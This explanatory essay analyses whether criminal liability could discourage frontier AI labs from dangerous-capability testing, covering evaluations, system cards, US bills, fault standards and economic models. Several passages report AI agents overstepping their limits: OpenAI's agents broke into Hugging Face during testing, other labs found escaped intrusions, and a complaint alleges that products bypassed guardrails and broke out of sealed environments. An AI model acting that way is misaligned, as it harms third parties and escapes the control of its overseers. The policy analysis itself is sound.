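# Would Criminal Exposure Make Frontier AI Labs Stop Testing for Dangerous Capabilities?

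## Dangerous-capability testing, system cards and the criminal law that could apply

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They test whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and they publish much of what they find. They began doing so before any law required it. During 2026, American legislators and state prosecutors started asking whether a lab, or the people who run it, should be criminally liable for what a model does. This matters for testing because a document showing that a lab knew its model could hack is useful to prosecutors as well as the public.

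### What the labs test and what they publish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm. It measures what the model can do when someone pushes it, which may differ a good deal from how it behaves with ordinary customers. The system card that OpenAI published in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, includes a typical example, the cyber range. Engineers build an emulated computer network with realistic flaws and misconfigurations and give the model an intruder's objective inside it. The model has to plan a route and chain together exploits of several weaknesses. The score is the share of attempts in which the model reaches the objective.

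The score matters because the lab's safety framework, a policy the lab writes and publishes itself, links test results to safeguards or to a halt. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI bases that judgement on several tests, including the cyber range, and no single score decides it. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

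A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. A model given one attempt and no tools may fail a task it would solve with a command line, a place to keep notes, better instructions and twenty tries. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, and readers cannot easily detect this from the final score alone.

Safeguards also complicate the measurement. Labs train their models to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. If testers leave these on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it refused to use it. Users find ways around refusals, and thieves could copy a model and remove the refusals, so the lab needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. Testers therefore often turn the filters off or use a version of the model that was not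 trained to refuse. The resulting record describes a system more dangerous than the product on sale, which could look bad to a jury that does not know why testers removed the safeguards.

A system card is the document that a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards (Google calls it a "model card"). It usually covers dangerous capabilities, the model's tendency to deceive or misbehave, its handling of topics such as self-harm and child safety, and why the lab considers release acceptable. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Its competitors adopted the practice voluntarily, and legal duties to publish came later. The lab chooses most of what goes in. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that outsiders still see little of the labs' testing procedures and internal governance, so the companies and the evaluators they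 hire do most of the checking of safety claims.

### Offences that already exist

A company or person can face criminal exposure, the chance of being investigated, charged or convicted, without a special AI law. When the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* on 9 November 2026, the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A prosecutor would have to use general offences, most of which require a wrongful act and a mental element, meaning something the accused knew, foresaw or failed to notice.

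Homicide is the most serious of these. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, starts with the Ford Pinto case, in which Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money. The jury acquitted. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver. The guide's example of a successful prosecution comes from outside technology. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, following about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. In a comparable AI case, a developer would have to receive credible, repeated warnings that its model was facilitating specific and imminent harm,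 and still refuse to add feasible safeguards.

Prosecutors could also treat a lab as a helper in its customers' crimes, but that requires more than knowledge of the crimes. Officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, faced trial and possible prison because staff edited prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation and coached the advertisers. FedEx was charged with carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it had given those customers the same service as everyone else, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A lab offering a general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx than Backpage. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, also said in August 2025 that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime, though he was speaking about digital assets.

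Recent events have drawn attention to a third candidate, hacking law. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents were taking a cyber evaluation, so the harm arose from the testing itself. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without authorisation. As Dickinson Wright points out, intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued over OpenAI's agents under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, but that suit is civil.

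Just Security rates developers' overall risk of conviction for their own conduct as "currently likely low", but expects it to rise as models grow stronger and people understand their risks better. An investigation can be costly even without a conviction, and state attorneys general, including Florida's and Arizona's, opened investigations in 2026.

### Bills that would add new offences

The GUARD Act has progressed furthest. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it in autumn 2025 to protect minors from chatbots, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), a companion bill was introduced in the House the same day, and the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote.

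The committee's changes make a bad test result before release weaker evidence of an offence, though it is still evidence. As introduced, the offence in U.S. Congress' *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025) covered anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. Under that wording, a single internal test in which the chatbot misbehaved could have provided most of the proof of the mental element, even if no child ever saw such a reply. The version the committee reported covers only making a chatbot publicly available, and the defendant must know or recklessly disregard that the chatbot actually engages minors in such conduct, or solicits, induces or coerces them into suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, and the text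 contains no prison term.

The tests at stake there are child-safety tests. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would reach dangerous-capability evaluations directly. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities, which are what cyber-range tests measure.

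The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, goes much further. It would prohibit AI that surpasses humans in most cognitive domains and halt work on advanced models until a new federal department is ready to license them. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists the "precursor" capabilities that the ban would also cover, including helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, resisting shutdown, and deceiving people to escape oversight. Labs already test for several of these. Under this bill, a positive result could show that the model itself was illegal, as well as what the lab knew. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described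 it. In November, The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reported that it was gaining momentum with the incoming Democratic majority in Congress, though moderates' support was uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so none of the three bills will be easy to pass.

### State AI laws with civil penalties

The states have moved faster than Congress, and their main AI statutes rely on civil enforcement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's law on companion chatbots and children takes effect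 the same month. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the attorney general can sue under that law and that a court could award damages, shut the chatbot down or order data destroyed. California also passed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under ordinary consumer-protection law.

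A civil remedy can be more severe than a criminal fine. For a company with revenue in the billions, losing a product would hurt far more than a $250,000 criminal fine. If criminal law changes a large lab's conduct, it will probably be through the stigma of a conviction, the reach of a criminal investigation and, above all, the threat to individuals.

### The company, the executive and the researcher

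The Supreme Court held in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates, that a corporation can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Executives can also be prosecuted and, unlike the company, imprisoned. But prosecutors must usually prove that the individual executive had the required state of mind, so it matters who read which test report. In the Backpage case, the chief executive pleaded guilty and a jury convicted other officers, whereas Ford stood trial as a company.

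The bills differ in whom they would punish and how. The GUARD Act's offences apply to "any person" and carry only fines, though Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), presents the penalties as aimed at companies. Murphy describes the agent bill as a threat of prison for the heads of big AI companies. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, decision-makers at authorised companies and people unaffiliated with any such company could go to prison for reckless violations. Company staff without decision-making roles would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. Florida has already named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants in a civil suit.

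Of the three, the researcher who runs an evaluation seems to face the least risk of prosecution, because measuring a hazard is seldom a crime and the researcher rarely decides on release. The researcher is more likely to be called as a witness, or to have a message about a worrying score used in court. That possibility can still make people careful about what they write down.

### The worry

If liability depends on what a lab knew, every evaluation could create evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer might advise creating less. A lab could test less, by dropping evaluations or by running them with weak elicitation so that nothing alarming turns up. It could test as before but publish less, with thinner system cards. Or it could have a law firm or an outside evaluator hold the results so that they are not in its own files. The first response is defensive ignorance in the strict sense, which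 means choosing not to learn or record a risk because knowing about it would raise one's legal liability.

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that criminal liability would discourage AI labs from testing for dangerous capabilities. The digital-rights group EFF warns that the GUARD Act's fines would lead developers to block young users, disable features or abandon some tools, but this concerns products rather than testing. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster. They nonetheless conclude that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability, which is close to the opposite of the worry about testing. Their case rests mostly on civil negligence, however, and does not show how a lab would behave if its executives faced prison.

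At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would pay more attention to how they develop and train their models (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). At the same hearing METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do. Several senators backed him, and in Krishnan's (2026) account, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, nobody raised the possibility that liability might make such disclosure harder to get.

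An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, comes closest to threatening the tests themselves. It calls for potential criminal penalties for labs that "push ahead with testing without appropriate safeguards". If that means running agents without containment, the Hugging Face break-in shows why someone would want such penalties. Read literally, the phrase would also cover the ordinary practice of switching off a model's refusals to find out what it can do.

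## Three ways a safety test can lead to criminal charges

Prosecutors could build a criminal case around a safety test in three ways. They could use the result to prove that the lab knew its model was dangerous. They could charge the lab with publishing false or misleading claims about the result. Or they could charge the lab over the test itself, if the model damaged someone else's systems during the test. Only the first gives a lab a direct reason to test less. The second gives it a reason to publish less, and the third gives it a reason to contain its models better.

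### The result as proof of what the lab knew

Most serious offences depend on the accused's state of mind, which prosecutors usually have to piece together from emails and witnesses. A test report, which is dated and probably lists its recipients, saves them much of that work. If a lab found in testing that its agent could break into a well-defended network, released the agent anyway, and the agent then broke into one, the lab would struggle to convince a jury that it didn't know this could happen.

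A cyber-range score shows what a model can do in an emulated network, but not that anyone at the lab knew the model would enter a particular company's servers. Current hacking law is concerned with the particular intrusion. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the current hacking statute for intrusions by AI agents. He also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are meant to be technology-neutral.

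Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could claim surprise, and that after several such incidents the next company is at least "knowing". This stretches the word from awareness of a particular intrusion to awareness that intrusions happen, and Kajunju concedes that applying the hacking statute would be complicated. His argument works better for offences that require only awareness of a risk. If other companies' incidents are enough to put a developer on notice, a lab would not become legally ignorant by scrapping its own tests.

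A lawyer might still make the opposite mistake and treat the agent's unlawful act as proof that the developer had a guilty mind. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion in October warned against this, but noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes.

The same test report can help the defence. A lab that found a dangerous ability, then added monitoring and blocked the attacks it had seen, has a record made at the time showing that it took the risk seriously. Just Security advises developers that their best protection is a demonstrable commitment to risk assessment, transparency and better safety practices. It expects exposure for developers who ignore mounting evidence of misuse, leave out widely recognised safeguards or suppress internal warnings. So a lab's lawyers should fear a file that contains an alarming result and no response.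 But a lab deciding whether to run a test doesn't yet know whether it will end up with that file. Adequate safeguards may be expensive, or nobody may know how to build them, and the launch date may already be public.

### The published report as a false statement

Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman illustrates how a plaintiff might attack a lab's public claims. Dickinson Wright describes the theory as ordinary consumer protection, under which a company may not overstate how safe or accurate its product is. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. Its complaint also alleges that, in late September, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products had bypassed guardrails or broken out of sealed environments. A plaintiff in a deception case tries to show that the company's reassuring claims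 did not match what it knew.

A criminal fraud case would be much harder to win than a civil one. American fraud offences generally require an intent to deceive someone out of money or property, so a mistaken number in a system card would not be nearly enough. A prosecutor would need evidence of something like an executive reading a frightening test result and then approving a statement that contradicted it, to keep customers buying.

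A deception charge requires a statement, so this threat affects what a lab publishes. A result that stays in the lab's files misleads nobody unless the lab says something inconsistent with it. The lab can therefore reduce its exposure by dropping the word "safe", describing a result vaguely or leaving a test out of the system card. Cancelling the test would not help, because an untested safety claim is easier to attack than a tested one, and a lab that wants to keep advertising a safe product needs to check that it is safe.

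The one exception concerns elicitation. Suppose a system card reports that a model failed at network attacks after a test with few attempts and poor tools. Engineers then propose a better test. If the model succeeds, the lab will know that its published claim is misleading, so a lab that wants to keep the claim has a reason to reject the proposal. It could also run the better test and correct the card, which would be somewhat embarrassing.

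Accurate publications can also serve as admissions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face hack would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to CyberScoop. Those reports described an actual break-in, whereas a system card mostly records abilities and so contains much less that could be used as an admission. Investigators can also subpoena unpublished records, so not publishing would delay them more than it would stop them.

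OpenAI is using publication as a defence. Dickinson Wright reports that, in response to the suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the company points to the technical report it published and to its decisions to slow development and hold back a model that missed its safety standards. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because California already requires them to publish safety frameworks, but they can still use vaguer language.

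### The test run as the harmful act

A model can also cause harm during the test itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The lawyer Darryl Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that OpenAI was evaluating those agents internally with reduced safeguards. After the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions it had missed. They came from test environments that had not been sealed off because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

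Existing criminal law barely covers such cases. Prosecutors would almost certainly charge a human employee who did what the agents did, and could charge the company as well. But no employee told the agents to break in, and an agent is not an employee. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He saw more promise in state tort law and in the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Slabe describes the conduct as criminal in substance but not covered by the law.

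If Congress closed that gap, the lab's offence would be letting the agent out, which it could avoid while still running the test. Speakers at the October discussion asked whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment adequately, monitored the agents and reacted fast enough once it discovered what they were doing. A lab can do better on all three and still get the test score. The change would also give labs a clearer idea of when to remove safeguards. Testers have good reason to switch off a model's refusals, but a lab that did so in an environment with a route to the internet would struggle to justify that in court.

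Containment can make tests less informative. The most informative ones give the agent tools, time, many attempts and a realistic target, and a sealed network is a poorer copy of the real internet. A lab facing heavy penalties for an escape might run fewer of those tests, or smaller ones. But giving up evaluations would not remove the risk, because training can produce the same behaviour. Keith reports that Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traced the Hugging Face incident to a reinforcement-learning run between May and July. In this kind of training, developers let a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Slabe and METR instead describe the incident as part of an evaluation. If Mehta is right, a lab that cancelled every safety test would still have agents looking for shortcuts on its servers, with fewer people studying what they could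 do.

### One attack under six rules

How serious the knowledge problem is depends on how the offence is worded. Suppose two otherwise identical labs sell AI agents with the same hacking ability and the same safeguards. Before release, one lab ran a cyber-range test and recorded that its agent could carry out a network attack, while the other never ran such a test. Some months later, a customer of each lab gives the agent an ordinary task. To finish it, the agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to and crashes the emergency room's computers.

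The table shows how each version would fare under each rule, assuming the rule covered the case. Knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence are standard levels of fault in American criminal law. The reason-to-know rule comes from the pending AI Agent Accountability Act, the responsible-officer rule from food and drug cases, and the failure-to-prevent rule from Slabe's proposal.

| Rule | What the prosecutor must prove | If the lab tested | If the lab did not test |
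|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The lab was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal | The report proves awareness of the ability, but not of this break-in; conviction unlikely | Safer still, unless it avoided the test in order not to know |
| Recklessness | The lab consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk | Most exposed: the report shows it was conscious of the risk, so its defence rests on its safeguards | Better placed, though staff warnings or other labs' incidents may prove awareness |
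| Criminal negligence | The lab missed a serious risk that a reasonable developer would have noticed, and the lapse was gross | It cannot say it overlooked the risk, but can show that it looked and what it did next | The missing test becomes part of the case against it |
| Reason to know (AI Agent Accountability Act) | The lab knew, or had reason to know, of the hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Knowledge is settled; the argument is about safeguards | Probably had reason to know anyway; must defend safeguards that it never measured against the threat |
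| Responsible corporate officer (*Dotterweich*, *Park*) | The company broke the law and the executive had the power to prevent or correct it | The executive's knowledge makes no difference to guilt | The same; "nobody told me" is no defence |
| Failure to prevent (Slabe's proposal) | The lab's system caused serious harm, and the lab had developed and deployed it | The test supports a defence of reasonable precautions, if the lab acted on it | The lab must prove that it was careful, with little to show |

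The worry about testing is strongest for recklessness. A prosecutor who has the test report no longer needs to argue about whether the lab was conscious of the risk, only about whether the risk was substantial with the safeguards in place and whether releasing the model justified it. Just Security's guide says that awareness of generalised risks would rarely be enough, and its benchmark for a conviction is a defendant who has had repeated, specific warnings. A cyber-range score is far more specific than a statement that AI could be misused, but far less specific than the thirty or so incidents with Marjorie Knoller's dogs. The guide also expects aggressive prosecutors to try lower grades of fault, such as deliberate indifference, partly to set a precedent. A written test result would be attractive evidence in such a case.

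A lab that hasn't run a test looks better off under both the knowledge and recklessness standards. Courts partly address this through wilful blindness, a doctrine that lets a jury treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

Under criminal negligence, by contrast, a prosecutor could argue that failing to test is itself evidence of carelessness. In civil suits, Dickinson Wright expects plaintiffs to argue that a company deployed something it knew or should have known was risky without reasonable safeguards. In the hospital case, the prosecutor could argue that hacking by AI agents is a publicised danger and that the leading labs test for it under their own safety frameworks. A developer that released an agent without checking would therefore have fallen well below what others in its position do, and would be at fault for not knowing. The Ford Pinto trial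 supports this argument, since Just Security reads it as showing that prosecutors can bring a case where a company knew of grave risks and departed substantially from accepted safety standards.

The court would still have evidence without a test report. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine the AI system itself to trace fault back to the people who built and used it. The system's safety architecture would stand in for its developer's standard of care, its pursuit of goals for intent, and its predictions for foresight. A lab would then have to account for the missing monitoring or weak access controls whether or not it had written a memo about them. An expert could also test the agent after the attack and tell the jury how easily the lab could have found the ability. However, Mukherjee and Chang work through cases in tort, civil rights, constitutional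 law and antitrust, so the method has not been tested against the higher standard of proof in a hacking prosecution.

The carelessness argument has two weak points. First, it judges a lab against industry practice, which the labs themselves set, so if they all cut back on testing together, each would look normal. Second, it works better against a lab that ran no test than against one that ran a bad test. A defendant with a real, documented evaluation and a low score can say he looked and found nothing, and the prosecutor would then have to persuade a jury that the test did too little to draw out the model's capabilities. Criminal negligence usually requires a gross lapse, so an arguable choice of test method would probably not be enough.

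### Reason to know in the AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's agent bill appears to have become broader before it was announced. In a newspaper article on 29 September, MeriTalk reported, he said prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Under that wording, the lab that had skipped the test could have argued that it did not know. The bill that he and Chris Murphy announced two days later also covers developers who *had reason to know* of an agent's hacking capabilities, according to MeriTalk. Hawley may have been writing loosely in the article, but the broader wording takes away most of what a lab could gain by not testing.

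The developer must have had reason to know of a capability, but it need not have expected an attack. OpenAI was already treating a coding model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and the incidents since then have been front-page news, so any frontier lab would struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect its best agent could hack. The lab's own test may therefore be nearly irrelevant to that part of the case. A small developer, or the developer of a model that nobody would expect to be good at break-ins, could make that claim more plausibly, and a surprising test result could still determine whether it was guilty.

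Whether a developer is liable depends on its safeguards. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions "reasonable safeguards" but doesn't define them, list any or specify whether testing counts as one. Unless Congress or a regulator defines the term, judges and juries would have to decide what it means case by case. They could look to the recommendations that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave the Senate subcommittee. He called for evaluators embedded with developers during training and internal use, and for labs to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. Judges and juries could also look to the accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September, with its "layers of controls and audits". The accord is voluntary, but a prosecutor could fairly ask why a company had not done what its chief executive agreed to.

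If testing counts as a safeguard, the untested lab in the hospital case is in serious legal trouble, since it left out one of the precautions and could not show that the others worked. If testing doesn't count, a lab with good containment and monitoring might be safe from prosecution without ever measuring its model's dangerous capabilities. Whether testing counts will shape the bill's effect on testing more than the size of any penalty.

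The bill's separate offence for operators, the people who run agents, requires that the agent recklessly cause hacking damage. The current federal statute already punishes reckless damage, but only by someone who meant to get into the computer without permission, and the new offence seems designed to remove that requirement. It is unclear what it means for an agent to be reckless, since the law does not recognise an AI as having a state of mind. A lab testing its own model would presumably be both operator and developer, so an escape like the one in July could expose it to liability in both roles. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences, which would let them stop a dangerous series of tests without a criminal trial.

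### Executives who need not have known

Two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs show that an offence need not require knowledge. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the defendant was the president of a supermarket chain that kept food in a rodent-infested warehouse. Lawyers call the rule in these cases the responsible corporate officer doctrine. As Slabe summarises it, the officer need not have committed the act or known about it, but he has a defence if he can show that he was powerless to prevent it.

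Under such a rule, an executive gains nothing by avoiding test results. In *Park* the Court described a duty to seek out and remedy violations, and for an AI lab, seeking them out would naturally mean testing. To plead powerlessness, the chief executive in the hospital case would have to explain why he could not have delayed the release, and few chief executives could do that convincingly. The doctrine therefore gives executives a reason to learn what their models can do, but that knowledge would help them at trial only to the extent that it had helped them avoid harm.

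The Park doctrine does not currently apply to AI. Prosecutors would first need a statute that made it an offence for a company to release an agent without proper safeguards. The doctrine also developed around crimes with light punishments. Park was fined $250, and courts would be more reluctant to send someone to prison for years for something he neither did nor knew about.

### Failure to prevent, and the case against strict criminal liability

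Slabe, who worked on workplace-manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, wants the trial to focus on whether the company took enough care. He starts from section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, under which prosecutors must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The court then convicts the organisation unless the organisation proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its fraud-prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances. The company bears this burden because it holds the evidence.

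Legally, an AI cannot commit fraud or any other crime, so Slabe replaces the underlying crime with harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. They would not need to prove that the system, or anyone at the company, knew or intended anything. Deployment would include using a system inside the company, which looks broad enough to cover a test run in which the system escapes. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm.

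Slabe considered and rejected a simpler fix. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has argued that courts should treat an AI's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it, much as they do with employees. Slabe objects that the firm's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. He adds that Diamantis would have courts infer a corporate state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which prosecutors may find hard to prove. A rule based on harm and precautions would not require proof of anyone's state of mind, human or artificial.

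He also rejects strict criminal liability, under which a court would convict the lab for the harm alone, however careful it had been. He accepts strict liability in civil claims for abnormally dangerous activities and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline, but gives several reasons against it for serious crimes. The Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public-welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that a crime requires fault when the penalty and stigma are severe. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Strict criminal liability would also deter useful work, because AI has a far wider range of benefits than the activities usually subject to strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste. Finally, a strict criminal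 offence would be politically difficult to pass.

The choice also affects testing. Under strict criminal liability, a test result could neither prove a lab's guilt nor help to clear it, so labs would lose the motive for deliberate ignorance that a recklessness standard gives them. They would still want to know what their models could do, if only to prevent harm, but they would have no legal reason to record it. Slabe's defence gives them one, because the lab has to persuade the court with evidence, and the obvious evidence is its records of its evaluations and of the changes it made in response. A lab that never tested would have to explain how its precautions could have been reasonable when it did not know what it was guarding against.

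Slabe is too optimistic, though, in saying that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about." What counts as a reasonable precaution depends on the danger, so an alarming result raises the standard the lab must meet. In the hospital case, the lab that tested would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for an agent it knew could carry out a network attack, and a jury that had just heard about the emergency room might judge those safeguards harshly. A lab that ran a weak test and got a mild result would have an easier standard to meet, until the prosecutor's expert showed the jury what a proper test would have found.

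## When it pays a lab not to test

Economists who study accident law have asked since the early 1990s when a company is better off not knowing how dangerous its product is. Their models mostly concern compensation rather than prison, but they help distinguish legal rules that reward ignorance from rules that punish it. A lab's lawyers would have to make much the same calculation about whether to test.

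### Liability and the incentive to learn

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the basic results in 1992. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) restates them before adding insurance. In its model, a company is about to start an activity that may do small or large damage, and it can find out which before it decides how much to spend on precautions. If *x* is that spending, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *d* the damage, the company does best to choose the *x* that makes *x + p(x)d* as small as possible. A company that knows *d* can do this, while one that doesn't must choose a single level of spending as a compromise between the small and large damage.

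Under strict liability, a company saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it avoids, so information is worth as much to the company as to everyone else. Shavell concluded that the company will therefore learn as much as society would want.

Negligence rules are less predictable, because a court can treat a company that never found out in several ways. Suppose the court asks only whether the company took the care appropriate to what it actually knew. A company that always meets this standard never pays damages, so learning that its activity is dangerous only obliges it to spend more on precautions. Let *q* be the chance that the activity is dangerous, and let *D*, *S* and *U* be the cost of the care the court would require of a company that knows its activity is dangerous, knows it is safe, or doesn't know. Ignorance is cheaper on average whenever *qD + (1 − q)S* is greater than *U*, which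 is always true if the required care rises faster and faster as the possible damage grows.

Criminal offences that require knowledge or recklessness work much like this rule, since they judge defendants by their state of mind. At the other extreme, a court could treat the failure to find out as negligence in itself and hold the company liable for any harm. The AI Agent Accountability Act would come close to that if Congress counted testing among its "reasonable safeguards." A court could also set the standard by the true danger, whether or not the company knew of it, which resembles the bill's reason-to-know wording. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that uninformed companies spend too little on care under that rule.

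Liability can also push companies to learn too much. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that a negligence rule can do this, because a company that learns the right level of care and meets it avoids all liability.

Even under strict liability, insurance can give a company a reason not to investigate its risk. A company that insures without knowing its risk pays an average premium, while one that investigates first may face a much higher premium. For a cautious company, the chance of a higher premium can outweigh the benefit of knowing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle design a policy that removes this problem by charging every company the same premium and paying a rebate to those that learn of a danger and buy the extra precautions. They exclude prison and other non-monetary punishments from their analysis because nobody can insure against them.

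Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, analyzed this problem in criminal law in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She considered a company that is liable for its employees' crimes, whatever it did to stop them. Spending on internal policing deters some employees, but it also uncovers crimes that the government might never have found, and the company is then fined for them. If the second effect is larger, the company polices less, and raising the fine can lead to more crime. Capability tests fit her argument only loosely, because the lab has usually committed no crime for a test to uncover. Monitoring customers' use of a released agent is a closer match, since it can reveal break-ins that victims never traced to the lab.

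*Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, a more recent paper by Frances Xu Lee, models sellers who are strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about until the first customers suffered it. In this model, secrecy appears to affect how much sellers test. They have a reason to test more than they should in secret, so that they can quietly fix or withdraw a bad product before the public notices. They also have a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Many employees at frontier labs care a great deal about safety, so a leak is realistic. But the model covers only harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the tests at frontier labs are meant to find dangers that can be known in advance.

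In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) wrote that fear of civil negligence suits could discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting the risks of their models. They suggested requiring the investigation by law, counting it as evidence of care, or replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks. Which of these would work depends on how much a lab stands to gain or lose by testing.

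### An invented lab and a $2 million test

The lab and figures in this example are invented. The lab is about to release a model that has a 0.2 chance of having a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into hospital networks. If the model has the capability and the lab does nothing, the chance that it causes serious harm is 0.05. A $30 million fix would reduce that to 0.01. A test costs $2 million and catches the capability 90% of the time. If harm occurs, the lab loses $1 billion apart from any punishment, for example through lost customers. It also pays a penalty of $2 billion if it knew of the danger and $100 million if it did not.

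The table multiplies each cost by the chance that the lab has to pay it.

| Expected cost | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| The test | $0 | $2M |
| The fix, if the test finds the capability | $0 | 0.2 × 0.9 × $30M = $5.4M |
| Harm despite the fix, with the $2B penalty | $0 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 × $3B = $5.4M |
| Harm from a capability the lab never found, with the $100M penalty | 0.2 × 0.05 × $1.1B = $11M | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $1.1B = $1.1M |
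| **Total** | **$11M** | **$13.9M** |

The lab saves $2.9 million by not testing, but the public is worse off because the chance of serious harm rises from 0.28% to 1%.

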